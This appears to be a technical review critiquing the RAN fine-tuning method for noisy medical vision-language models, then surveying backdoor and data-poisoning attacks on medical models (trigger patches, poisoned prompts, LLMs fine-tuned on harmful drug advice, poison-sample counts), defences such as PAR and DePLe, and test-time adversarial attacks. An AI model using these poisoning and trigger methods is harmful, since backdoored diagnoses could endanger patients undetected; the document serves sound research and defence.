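RAN beat NMTune in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.1 points. Han and colleagues suggest this is because NMTune corrects the effects of label noise, while their new loss targets adversarial noise. The results don't test this explanation, because the paper has no NMTune score for the clean model. If RAN led by as much on that model, its advantage would come from being a better regulariser in general, rather than from countering adversarial noise.

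A separate experiment with random noise in the captions doesn't support the explanation either. The table shows RAN's improvement over linear probing on ChestX-ray14.

| Noise in the captions | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted edits | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Random noise | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

RAN helped more against crafted edits than against random noise. But on the clean model, which had neither, it beat linear probing by 1.6 points, or 2.2 using the higher of the two scores. That gain is larger than at any level of random noise and about the same as against crafted edits.

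### Which losses did the work

Han and colleagues also switched the three losses on and off, using the clean model and the one with 20% altered images.

| Losses added to MLP tuning | ChestX-ray14, clean | ChestX-ray14, 20% noise | SLAKE, clean | SLAKE, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 80.2 | 82.8 | 81.8 |
| Consistency | 81.2 | 80.5 | 83.0 | 82.1 |
| Covariance | 81.7 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
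| Class separation | 81.4 | 80.9 | 83.2 | 82.1 |
| Consistency and covariance | 81.9 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| All three | 82.5 | 81.8 | 83.8 | 83.0 |

Each loss helped or made no difference, and all three together did best in every column. Han and colleagues say the covariance and class-separation losses helped the clean model less than the noisy one because both were designed to correct changes caused by noise. The scores show this clearly only for the class-separation loss on ChestX-ray14, where, used alone, it added 0.2 points to the clean model and 0.7 to the noisy one. On SLAKE, it added 0.4 points to the clean model and 0.3 to the noisy one. The covariance loss alone added about half a point in every case.

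The last two rows are more informative because they show what the new loss adds to the two older ones. It added 0.6 points to the clean model and 0.5 to the noisy one on ChestX-ray14, and 0.4 and 0.3 on SLAKE. So the loss that Han and colleagues designed against adversarial noise helped the model that had learned from attacked images no more than it helped the clean one. The two losses from NMTune helped the noisy model slightly more, adding 1.1 points against 0.7 on ChestX-ray14 and 0.9 against 0.6 on SLAKE, but differences of 0.3 or 0.4 could easily be chance.

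These scores also suggest why RAN beat NMTune. On ChestX-ray14 with 20% noise, NMTune scored 80.7. The table shows a score of 81.3 without NMTune's loss for the leading singular value, and 81.8 with class separation added. If Han and colleagues ran both experiments with the same settings, about half of RAN's 1.1-point lead came from removing that loss.

Chen and colleagues had found the opposite, a small gain, when they added that loss to the other two. They meant it to help mainly on out-of-domain data, but Han and colleagues tested different combinations of losses only on in-domain data. It is therefore unknown whether dropping the loss helped or hurt RAN on CheXpert and VQA-RAD.

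### How much of the gain is repair

On photographs, NMTune helped clean models about as much as noisy ones, which suggests that it repaired little of the damage from noise. RAN does only a little better on medical images. In the experiment on separate losses, RAN added 1.6 points on ChestX-ray14 to the model pre-trained with 20% altered images and 1.3 points to the clean model, so only 0.3 of the 1.6 points could be repair. If the lower score of 81.9 is used for the clean model with RAN, that model gains 0.7 points, and 0.9 of the 1.6 points could be repair.

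Another way to run the same test is to measure how much accuracy a model loses when noise rises from 0% to 30%, and check whether RAN reduces that loss. Where a cell has two figures, they again correspond to the two clean scores.

| Dataset | Altered part | Loss with MLP tuning | Loss with RAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | Images | 2.2 | 2.0 or 1.4 |
| ChestX-ray14 | Captions | 1.5 | 1.8 or 1.2 |
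| SLAKE | Images | 2.3 | 2.1 or 2.5 |
| SLAKE | Captions | 1.9 | 1.4 or 1.8 |
| CheXpert | Images | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| CheXpert | Captions | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| VQA-RAD | Images | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| VQA-RAD | Captions | 2.3 | 2.1 |

There is no reliable sign that RAN repairs the in-domain damage. For altered images on SLAKE, the performance loss shrinks by 0.2 points or grows by 0.2, depending on which clean score is used. All four out-of-domain losses shrink. The best result is on CheXpert with altered images, where RAN recovered 0.8 of the 4.6 points lost, or about a sixth. However, the paper has only one clean RAN score for CheXpert. If that score is as uncertain as the one for ChestX-ray14, most of the 0.8-point recovery could disappear.

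Han and colleagues give another sign of repair, which Chen and colleagues had also claimed for NMTune. The unexpected in-domain advantage of slight noise became smaller. With 5% altered images, the ChestX-ray14 score was 1.2 points above the clean model's with linear probing and 0.4 or 1.0 points above it with RAN. But the advantage could shrink without any repair, either because an unusually good score leaves less room for improvement or because part of it was luck, which may not recur when a second method is trained on the same features.

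A method like RAN is unlikely to repair much of the damage from pre-training, because RAN and MLP tuning train networks of the same shape on the same fixed features. MLP tuning could therefore find any classifier that RAN can, and RAN's extra losses only change which one training produces. Those losses may steer training away from features that carry memorised errors, but they can't restore a distinction that the encoder never learned.

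RAN can still be useful to a hospital, which cares about the final score rather than the source of the gain. With 20% of images altered, RAN brought the noisy model to 81.8 on ChestX-ray14 and 83.0 on SLAKE, slightly above the clean model with plain MLP tuning. On CheXpert it reached 80.5, 2.4 points below the clean model with MLP tuning. The remaining damage is largest on images from another source, which a hospital is least likely to test.

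### Trials on four published models

To test whether RAN would help models that people use in practice, Han and colleagues applied it to four medical models and had them answer questions about images.

| Model | SLAKE, baseline | SLAKE, RAN | VQA-RAD, baseline | VQA-RAD, RAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 88.9 | 90.2 | 79.8 | 80.9 |
| PubMedCLIP | 82.5 | 83.1 | 80.0 | 80.5 |
| LLaVA-Med | 84.2 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
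| PMC-CLIP | 88.0 | 89.7 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

Seven of the eight scores rose, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. The other fell by 0.1 points, which is not meaningful because a single answer among VQA-RAD's 451 test questions changes the score by more than that. The paper doesn't define the baseline. If it is a linear probe or another method without an MLP, part of the gain comes from the MLP and not from RAN's losses. The paper also doesn't explain how RAN's classifier was attached to LLaVA-Med, which normally generates free-text answers.

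Han and colleagues suggest that PubMedCLIP improved only slightly because its pre-training set was small and of high quality, while the other models were trained on larger and probably noisier sets. In a review, Lin and colleagues list about 80,000 pairs for PubMedCLIP, 660,000 for LLaVA-Med, 1.6 million for PMC-CLIP and 15 million for BiomedCLIP. The two models with the largest sets had the largest average gains, but LLaVA-Med gained less than PubMedCLIP on average (0.4 points against 0.55) despite having eight times as much data.

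Han and colleagues' own clean model is a better test of whether a gain from RAN indicates noise. Its medical training data came from ROCOv2, an updated version of the dataset behind PubMedCLIP, and more than half of ROCOv2's images were already in the original. If a gain indicated noise, this model should have gained as little as PubMedCLIP, but it gained at least 1.0 points on SLAKE and 0.8 on VQA-RAD compared with MLP tuning.

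Gains on published models can't show whether a method works by countering noise, because nobody knows how noisy the models' pre-training data was. In research on ordinary photographs, similar gains have been interpreted in two ways. Chen and colleagues used a large vision transformer trained on LAION-2B as an example of a noisy model, and NMTune improved its in-domain accuracy by 1.3 points over MLP tuning. Ru and colleagues described what seems to be the same model as clean. Their method, which makes a classifier less sensitive to small random changes in the features, improved the model's linear probe by 1.2 points, and they presented this as an unexpected benefit beyond removing noise.

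Ru and colleagues' results also show that a regulariser may add little when added to an MLP. Across five image models, their regularisation loss raised the average accuracy of linear probes by 0.8 to 1.4 points. With an MLP, it raised four of the averages by 0.2 to 0.6 points and lowered the fifth by 0.7. RAN's gains of about one point over MLP tuning compare well with these, though the tasks are different.

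### Resistance to attacked test images

Han and colleagues report fine-tuning results for RAN only on unattacked test images and questions. These results measure clean accuracy after adversarial pre-training, so the robust accuracy of a classifier trained with RAN is unknown. Their statement that RAN can "effectively defend adversarial attacks" sounds like a claim about attacks on a working system, which these results don't support.

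RAN leaves the encoder as vulnerable to attack as it was. Han and colleagues' own attack shows how far a small change to the pixels can shift an image's features, and RAN's MLP receives those shifted features. A wider gap between classes might offer some protection, since an attacker would have to move the features further to change the diagnosis. But the MLP could also enlarge the shift, because none of the four losses limits how much Z changes when F changes slightly. The consistency loss comes closest, but it applies only to the training images, none of which the hospital has attacked.

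Han and colleagues did not compare RAN with MLP tuning on altered ChestX-ray14 test images, though they could easily have done so because they already had the attack and the classifiers. For a fair comparison, the attack would need to target the whole system, including the MLP, since an attack aimed only at the encoder might miss weaknesses in the new layers.

RAN is not evidence that adversarial training during fine-tuning can make models more reliable, because its fine-tuning data contains no attacked examples. Lin and colleagues make that claim about adversarial training after summarizing RAN, and it may be true.

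### Limits and later work

Han and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of task, chest X-ray classification and question answering, and attacked only radiology images and captions. They warn that the findings may not carry over to other medical images or text. They also call for work on other types of noise and on how noise affects a model's features. The paper doesn't report the singular values before and after RAN, so RAN's own effect on those features is also an open question.

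Han and colleagues kept the encoder fixed in all their RAN experiments, so it is also unclear whether RAN would add anything to LoRA or full fine-tuning. On photographs, those two methods narrowed the gap between clean and noisy models without any special loss functions. A hospital with access to the weights would need to run its own comparison of RAN and LoRA.

The paper appeared in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-technology conference, in November 2024. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of RAN or a medical method that builds directly on it. The evidence for RAN therefore still comes from one set of pre-trained models.

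The closest later medical work seems to be *GreenRFM* (2026), which introduces a radiology model and tests how wrong training labels affect it. The experiments start from the labels of Merlin, a collection of abdominal CT scans. One series flips between 0% and 100% of the confirmed labels, in steps of 20 percentage points. Three others change the labels marked as uncertain to negative, positive or a random mix of the two, to imitate annotators who are too cautious or too eager. All the models use the same loss function and are tested on the same unaltered data, so the experiments measure the damage from wrong labels but don't test ways to repair it. Models built this way would be useful for testing RAN, because they separate random mistakes from the kind that doctors and labelling software tend to make.

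## Poisoned data and hidden triggers in medical models (2024–2026)

In Han and colleagues' experiments, altered training pairs changed the models' scores on ordinary scans. A backdoor usually leaves these scores almost unchanged, because the planted behaviour appears only when an image carries the attacker's trigger. Since 2024, researchers have planted backdoors in several medical vision-language models, and in most tests the trigger worked on over 90% of the images that carried it. Fine-tuning can remove much of a backdoor from a general CLIP model, but there is very little evidence on whether it does the same in medical models.

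### Clean accuracy and backdoor accuracy

Suppose a hospital tests two copies of a model on 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 with pneumonia and 500 without. The unpoisoned copy gets 425 right in each group, so its clean accuracy is 85%. The backdoored copy gets 845 right in total, or 84.5%, a difference too small to raise suspicion.

Suppose an attacker adds the trigger, perhaps a small mark in one corner, to copies of the 500 pneumonia scans to make the model answer "no pneumonia". The backdoored model gives that answer for 490 of them, so its backdoor accuracy, also called the attack success rate, is 98%. The model without the backdoor is unaffected by the mark and still misses the same 75 cases, or 15%.

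If the test instead uses triggered copies of all 1,000 scans, the model without a backdoor answers "no pneumonia" 500 times, correctly for 425 healthy patients and wrongly for 75 patients with pneumonia. Its backdoor accuracy is then 50%. On a two-class task, a score near 50% can therefore mean that the trigger had no effect.

Average accuracy is a poor warning sign even during an attack. If the trigger appeared on the scans of five of the next 1,000 patients, all five could get a wrong result, but accuracy would fall by at most 0.5 percentage points.

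### The MedCLIP pilot

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) attacked MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model, in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*. MedCLIP matches an image with any report that has a similar label, even one from a different patient. This reduces the false negatives of ordinary contrastive training, but one wrong label can match an image with many wrong reports.

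The attacker in this study downloads the finished MedCLIP model, trains it further on partly poisoned data and uploads the altered copy to a public site. Jin and colleagues consider this easier than poisoning the original pre-training, which large companies usually run.

Their strongest attack combined wrong labels with an extra training stage, which moved the features of triggered images and held those of clean images in place. The table gives the results for the version of MedCLIP with a vision transformer. (Jin and colleagues abbreviate clean accuracy as "BA", which other researchers use for backdoor accuracy.)

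| Test set | Trigger | Clean accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDX | Small patch | 79.3% | 99.4% |
| COVIDX | Faint change to the whole image | 77.4% | 100% |
| RSNA pneumonia | Small patch | 75.5% | 47.3% |
| RSNA pneumonia | Faint change to the whole image | 72.4% | 100% |

The patch may have had no effect on the RSNA images. The test set is split evenly between two classes, so 47.3% is about what a model unaffected by the patch would score if the researchers counted every image.

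These results don't include scores for the untouched MedCLIP, so they don't show how much the attack reduced accuracy on clean images. In a separate experiment that used only the extra training stage, the untouched model was right on 55% of clean MIMIC-CXR images and the attacked copy on about 54%. Adding a trigger lowered the attacked copy's accuracy to about 21% or 13%, depending on the trigger.

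The study reports the share of poisoned data inconsistently. The abstract gives 0.05%, the conclusion 5%, and the results section 0.5% for the faint trigger. The appendix lists proportions between 0.05 and 0.2, which would be 5% to 20%, with 20% for the patch on COVIDX. The abstract probably reports a proportion as if it were a percentage, so this study is not good evidence that one bad image in 2,000 is enough for the attack to work.

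Jin and colleagues argue that matching by label amplifies the poison. They found that the attack was much weaker with one image per batch and close to full strength with four. But the contrastive loss for a batch of one pair is always zero (−log 1), so the model learns nothing from the pair, whether it is clean or poisoned. Running the same attack on a model trained with ordinary pairs would be a better test.

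### A backdoor in a learned prompt

Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, showed that an attacker can plant a hidden trigger without changing the model's weights. They used prompt learning, a form of fine-tuning in which both encoders stay fixed and training adjusts only a few numbers placed before each class name in the text encoder's input. For example, a hospital might send some labelled images to a malicious company and get back a prompt suited to its task. The company has full access to the pre-trained model but only a few labelled images, and someone must later add the trigger to patients' scans.

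| Model | Test set | Clean accuracy, honest prompt | Clean accuracy, backdoored prompt | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | COVIDX | 82.2% | 80.5% | 99.4% |
| MedCLIP | RSNA | 60.3% | 61.0% | 96.5% |
| MedCLIP | MIMIC-CXR | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% |
| BiomedCLIP | COVIDX | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100% |
| BiomedCLIP | RSNA | 58.2% | 62.0% | 99.8% |
| BiomedCLIP | MIMIC-CXR | 35.1% | 36.8% | 99.6% |

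Clean accuracy changed by less than 2 points in four of the six cases, rose by 3.8 points for BiomedCLIP on RSNA, and fell by 11.3 points for MedCLIP on MIMIC-CXR. A hospital that had trained an unpoisoned prompt for comparison would have noticed that fall, but a hospital that pays someone else for a prompt usually has no other prompt to compare it with.

The attack also worked on models for tissue slides. Hanif and colleagues poisoned eight of 288 images of bowel tissue, which they describe as 5%, although it is 2.8%. Backdoor accuracy on this task was 58.6% at a stated poison rate of 1%, 95.2% at 3% and 99.9% at 5%.

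Some of this success may come from the trigger alone rather than the poisoned prompt. Hanif and colleagues computed the trigger against the fixed image encoder, much as in a test-time attack, so it might push scans towards the chosen diagnosis even with a clean prompt. They don't report testing this. If the trigger does work through the encoder alone, replacing the prompt would not stop it.

### Medical language models trained on harmful answers

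Poisoned fine-tuning can also change the advice that language models give. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, trained commercial and open models on harmful answers to questions about 1,000 hospital patients. The answers discouraged COVID-19 vaccination, recommended a dangerous drug combination or ordered unnecessary scans. GPT-4o recommended the drug combination for 0.5% of new patients after training on clean answers and for 60.2% after training on poisoned ones.

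Standard medical exams barely registered the change. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on two sets of medical questions after fine-tuning on each task.

| Fine-tuning task | MedQA, clean | MedQA, poisoned | PubMedQA, clean | PubMedQA, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 81.93 | 78.87 | 64.30 | 62.30 |
| Drugs | 80.83 | 80.20 | 67.70 | 61.20 |
| Diagnostic tests | 80.20 | 81.46 | 61.60 | 64.30 |

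The 6.5-point fall on PubMedQA for the drug task is about three times its standard error, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain it. But the three clean models also differ by up to 6.1 points, and the poisoned drug model scored about the same as the clean model for diagnostic tests. A hospital that saw only the poisoned model's score of 61.20 would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

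These models give harmful answers to ordinary questions about a patient's medication. They don't have backdoors in the strict sense, because no separate trigger is needed, and a hospital that checked the drug recommendations for a few dozen patients would find the problem. However, the experiments show that a general exam can miss harm in one specific task. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes a true backdoor in a clinical language model that classifies patient notes correctly unless they contain a trigger word.

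The lack of a trigger may also explain why Yang and colleagues needed so much poisoned data. For CT and X-ray recommendations, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the training answers were harmful. Without a trigger, every clean answer to the same question counteracts the poisoned ones. A trigger removes this conflict because the model can learn one answer for ordinary inputs and another for triggered inputs.

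### How few poisoned samples suffice

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested poisoning during pre-training on general text. In models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents reliably planted a backdoor that made the output useless when the trigger appeared. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The larger models were trained on far more clean text, but this did not protect them. For the largest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. A tiny γ in a huge dataset may therefore still mean enough poisoned examples for an attack to work.

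*Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.01% of the data was enough to backdoor CLIP, a contrastive model. In a dataset the size of BiomedCLIP's, that would be about 1,500 pairs. Nobody appears to have tested this on BiomedCLIP, and the medical experiments above poisoned models after pre-training.

Published poison rates for fine-tuning are much higher. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) is a benchmark that includes LLaVA-1.5, a general model that answers questions about images. In its tests, several image triggers worked poorly when 1% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, and all of them worked consistently at about 5%. But fine-tuning sets are small, so 5% can be a handful of images, as it was for the bowel-tissue prompt.

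### Poisoned images with correct captions

Most of these attacks give poisoned images wrong labels or captions, which a careful reviewer could spot. In a clean-label attack, the text stays correct and only the image changes. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of attack to models that write captions and answer questions. In its setup, the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and knows nothing about the model that someone will train on it.

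They tested four general models on everyday photographs, with 5% of the data poisoned. The attack made the models describe people as dogs in 84% to 88% of images containing the trigger. Earlier clean-label methods succeeded on 5% to 15% of images with the same models. With 2% of the data poisoned, the attack still succeeded about 60% of the time on LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy on ordinary questions was about 1 to 3 points lower than for models trained on clean data.

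Nobody seems to have tried this attack on medical images. If it worked there, a radiologist could not find the poison by comparing each image with its report, because the report would correctly describe the image. Software that compares image and text features might still detect the poison, since each altered image carries some features of a different scene.

### Removing a backdoor from CLIP by fine-tuning

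Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data may do little to remove a model's response to a trigger, because the trigger never appears in that data. Several methods therefore add a term to the contrastive loss that is meant to weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's text.

CleanCLIP trains the image and text encoders partly on their own. The model still learns to match clean images with their captions, but the image encoder also learns to match each image with a distorted copy, and the text encoder does the same with altered text. Because these extra tasks don't pair images with text, they should weaken a false association between the two. RoCLIP also uses distorted images, but pairs them with similar captions from a changing pool. It was designed for training from scratch.

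Singh and colleagues found that this works only when the distortions resemble the trigger. Random noise is probably among the distortions, which would explain CleanCLIP's success against noise triggers, but stripes and lettering survive them. Their own method, PAR, makes no use of strong distortions. It pushes the model's features away from those of the poisoned model, while training on clean pairs restores its normal performance:

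$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_{\text{image}} + S_{\text{text}}\right)$$

Each S measures how far the features have moved. It equals 2 − 2cos θ, where cos θ is the average cosine similarity between the old and new features of clean data. If that similarity falls from 1 to 0.9, S rises from 0 to 0.2. Once S passes a set threshold, the method drops that term from the loss so the model doesn't drift indefinitely.

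The table shows backdoor accuracy for a CLIP model before and after each repair.

| Trigger | Before repair | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch of random noise | 99.2% | 75.1% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| Random noise over the whole image | 99.4% | 1.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Overlaid text | 95.6% | 59.1% | 42.4% | 18.1% |

PAR did best in every row, but nearly a fifth of the attacks using overlaid text still succeeded. Such triggers deserve particular attention in medicine because they would be hard to notice among the side markers and other text that X-rays often carry.

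Repair also lowers accuracy and requires clean data. Clean accuracy was about 57% before repair, 53% after CleanCLIP or PAR, and 47% to 48% after RoCLIP. All three methods need access to the model's weights, and Singh and colleagues assume a set of 250,000 clean image-text pairs. For chest X-rays, a public collection such as MIMIC-CXR might come close to that, provided the attacker hasn't poisoned it too. Most other specialties have no comparable collection. PAR also worked with synthetic pairs, but a medical version would need an image generator that draws diseases correctly.

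Strong distortions can also make captions wrong, as Singh and colleagues point out for flipped images. Flipping a chest X-ray, for example, would swap the left and right lungs. *CleanerCLIP* (2024) relies more on changes to the text, adding correct and incorrect partial captions for a random sample of the clean pairs. In medicine, someone would have to check that the incorrect captions really were incorrect.

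### Defences tested on medical models

*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences developed for ordinary photographs remain largely unexplored on medical foundation models. It proposes a repair, DePLe, and tests it on MedCLIP, BiomedCLIP and two tissue-slide models. Given a suspect prompt like the one in BAPLe, DePLe trains a new prompt to classify a small set of clean labelled images correctly while moving away from the suspect one.

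Khan and colleagues report that DePLe lowered backdoor accuracy more consistently than blurring, compressing or otherwise altering the input images, and kept or improved clean accuracy. It takes little compute because both encoders stay fixed. But all four methods they compared it with alter images, so the results don't show whether moving away from the suspect prompt works better than discarding it and training a new one on the same clean images. DePLe also can't repair a backdoor in the encoder's weights, such as the one in the MedCLIP pilot. Khan and colleagues also found that some backdoored prompts kept working when moved to a different medical model, so downloading a prompt is a risk even if the model comes from a trusted source.

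Other defences try to detect a backdoor instead of removing it. STRIP overlays other pictures on an incoming image and checks whether the model's answer changes. If it doesn't, a trigger may be controlling the answer. This needs no retraining, only several extra predictions per scan. TIJO tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model, but it found only about 30% of the backdoors that Guo and colleagues had planted with CBV.

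Jin and colleagues tried three defences on their poisoned MedCLIP, none of which involved retraining the encoder:

- Distorting the test images lowered backdoor accuracy only from 99.8% to 98.1%.
- A detector trained on examples of clean and backdoored classifiers was right 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
- PatchGuard, which masks suspicious parts of an image, could guarantee a correct answer for only 8.5% of images, and accuracy on clean images was 36.9%.

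Yang and colleagues tried rewording each question before giving it to the poisoned language models. On GPT-4o, this lowered the attacks' average success rate by about 43 percentage points, but only by about 10 points when the poisoned training data also contained reworded questions. They also shrank the largest weights that LoRA had added to Llama 3.3, because LoRA weights tended to be larger in poisoned models. This reduced the X-ray attack's success rate from 100% to 72%, but the rate fell less for other tasks.

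### Why RAN's losses are unlikely to remove a trigger

None of these studies tested the covariance loss from NMTune and RAN, or RAN's class-separation loss, on a backdoored model, so the reasoning that follows is untested.

Both losses depend only on the features of the hospital's own training images. If none of those images carries the trigger, neither loss changes when the model misreads a triggered scan. The MedCLIP attack makes this worse because it barely changes the features of clean images. Their covariance and class centres would then be much the same as in an unpoisoned model, so the losses would have nothing unusual to correct.

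Suppose a backdoored encoder maps healthy scans to (1, 0), pneumonia scans to (0, 1), and any scan with the trigger to (1, 0). A classifier that the hospital trains on clean scans correctly learns that (1, 0) means healthy. A pneumonia scan with the trigger also maps to (1, 0), so the classifier labels it healthy. Widening the gap between the classes can make the classifier more confident in that wrong label.

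An attack that moves triggered scans to an unusual position in feature space, far from both classes, would have less predictable results. The new classifier might give them the attacker's diagnosis or a different one, but neither loss makes the correct diagnosis more likely. RAN's consistency loss is also counterproductive because it keeps the new features close to the suspect model's, whereas PAR is designed to move them away.

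RAN might appear to remove a backdoor in a learned prompt because it replaces the prompt with a newly trained classifier. Linear probing also replaces the prompt, but without RAN's extra loss terms, so a fair test would compare RAN with linear probing and MLP tuning on the same backdoored model.

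## Fine-tuning against attacked images at the time of use (2024–2026)

A test-time attack changes the scan that a finished model is about to read, so unlike planting a backdoor, it doesn't require interfering with training. A hospital can prepare for such attacks during fine-tuning, most directly by training the model on attacked images with the right labels. In two medical studies, this raised accuracy on attacked images by 14 to 59 percentage points and lowered it on ordinary images by 1.5 to 4 points. The gains may be overstated, because there are signs that the attacks in both studies were weaker than they could have been. Nobody appears to have tried any such defence on a model with known noise in its pre-training data.

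### Early warnings and tests on MedGemma

In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues warned that a small, carefully designed change to an input could make a medical system confidently wrong. Carne reports in *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack* that the team made algorithms diagnose harmless moles as malignant with 100% confidence.

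Finlayson and colleagues were especially concerned about fraud, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2019). For example, an insurer may have to pay for a procedure once a patient meets set criteria, which gives a dishonest clinic a reason to alter the scan. A later review, *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, lists their technical reasons for thinking medicine is exposed. Hospitals take images in a standard way, so an attack doesn't have to survive changes in lighting or position. Many systems share the same basic design, so an attack on one may work on others. Experts also disagree about difficult images, which makes tampering harder to prove. As of 2019, such attacks had little effect outside research, but Finlayson and colleagues already suggested that regulators assess resistance to them when reviewing medical devices.

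Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, attacked MedGemma with altered images of 18 confirmed cancers, three from each of six imaging types. When they had full access to the model's weights, over 80% of the attacks succeeded. This threat is realistic for an open model because anyone can download its weights. When they instead used other models, such as BiomedCLIP, to compute the alterations, 37% of the attacks succeeded against MedGemma, 44% against GPT-5 and 6% against Claude 4 Sonnet.

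These rates are rough because they come from only 18 cases. No whole number out of 18 gives 37%, but 20 out of 54 does, so Shiroshima and Takemoto may have counted each image once for each of the three models on which they computed the changes. If so, the 95% margin of error for the 37% is between ±13 and ±22 points, depending on how often the three versions of an image succeeded or failed together. The gap between MedGemma and GPT-5 could easily be due to chance, but the one between MedGemma and Claude 4 Sonnet probably isn't.

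### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training alternates between an attack and a correction. The inner step searches for the small change δ that most increases the model's loss on a training image x. The outer step adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the changed image, which keeps its correct label y:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

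The budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change. Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 levels, from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A common budget is 8/255, which lets a pixel at level 120 change to any level from 112 to 128, about 3% of the full range in either direction.

Such small changes work because their effects add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a simple model multiplies each value by either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds the results to get the log-odds of pneumonia. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction shifts the log-odds by 4.7, enough to cut the probability of pneumonia from 95% to 14%. If each value instead moves up or down at random by the same amount, the effects nearly cancel, and the log-odds typically shift by about 0.01. Training on random noise is therefore a poor substitute for the inner search.

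The search takes a lot of computation because projected gradient descent (PGD) with ten steps adds ten forward and backward passes through the network before each correction. It is also only approximate, so a model can learn to resist PGD and still fail against a better attack. Researchers therefore often test with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and counts an image as correct only if the model withstands them all.

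### DGHFA: a small model trained to resist attacks

*DGHFA* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines adversarial training with distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The teachers were CONCH for tissue slides and CXR-CLIP for chest X-rays. Each student was a ResNet-18 image encoder paired with its teacher's text encoder.

Earlier methods of this kind usually needed a teacher that could already resist attacks. DGHFA uses an ordinary teacher and adds two losses. The first matches the student's gradients to the teacher's. Gradients with respect to the pixels show which parts of an image would change the loss most, so matching them should teach the student to use the same edges and textures as the teacher. The published formula instead takes gradients with respect to each encoder's weights, but a transformer and a ResNet-18 have different numbers of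 weights, so one set of gradients can't be subtracted from the other. Xiao and colleagues presumably used pixel gradients, since both models take the same image as input.

The gradient loss gives more weight to images the teacher finds difficult. An image that the teacher classifies with 60% confidence gets a weight of 0.4, and one at 99% gets 0.01. According to the paper's text, another term favours classes that are easier to attack. The printed formula does the opposite, lowering the weight of a class whose loss is above average, so it probably has a sign error.

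The other added loss aligns features across attack strengths. For each image, Xiao and colleagues create several attacked copies, from mild to severe, and pull the features of each copy towards those of the original. At epoch t of T, a copy with strength s gets the weight

$$w_{s,t} = \frac{e^{\,2st/T}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\,2s't/T}}$$

Three copies with strengths 1, 2 and 3 each start with a weight of one third. Halfway through training, their weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and by the end the strongest copy has 87% of the weight. Robust accuracy stopped improving at about six copies per image.

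The complete loss also includes cross-entropy on clean and attacked images and a term that keeps the student's answers close to the teacher's. Xiao and colleagues trained with ten-step PGD at 8/255 and tested at the same budget. The table shows accuracy on nine types of bowel tissue (CRC100K) and on pneumonia X-rays (RSNA), both in-domain.

| Method | CRC100K, clean | CRC100K, AutoAttack | RSNA, clean | RSNA, AutoAttack |
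|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, ordinary fine-tuning | 97.3 | 63.6 | 89.5 | 54.5 |
| Small model, ordinary training | 92.7 | 44.5 | 78.2 | 29.5 |
| Small model, basic adversarial training | 75.8 | 62.7 | 70.2 | 46.7 |
| AdaAD, the best earlier distillation method | 93.2 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 66.9 |
| DGHFA | 95.8 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 68.4 |

On tissue images, DGHFA scored 22.7 points higher under attack than ordinary fine-tuning of the teacher, and 1.5 points lower on clean images. On X-rays, it gained 13.9 points under attack and lost 4.1 on clean images. Most of the gain under attack comes from adversarial distillation in general. DGHFA beat AdaAD by only 1.8 and 1.5 points under AutoAttack, and Xiao and colleagues report a single score for each method. Having a teacher matters much more, since basic adversarial training without one lowered the small model's clean accuracy on tissue by 16.9 points.

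The undefended models did suspiciously well under attack. After ordinary fine-tuning, the tissue teacher still classified 63.6% of images correctly under AutoAttack. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) attacked the general CLIP model with an eighth of that budget, and its average accuracy on 16 datasets fell from 61.5% to 2.7%. On PCAM, a set of tissue images, it fell from 52.0% to 0.1%. CONCH is a different model, but it wasn't trained to resist attacks either. Something probably weakened the attacks in the DGHFA tests. One possibility is that Xiao and colleagues computed them on one model and reused them on the others. The ranking of the methods may still be right, but the 86.3% figure is probably too high.

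### Randomized smoothing and its certificates

A defence that survives every known attack may fail against the next one. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. It works as follows:

1. Software makes many copies of a scan and adds different random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. The model classifies every copy.
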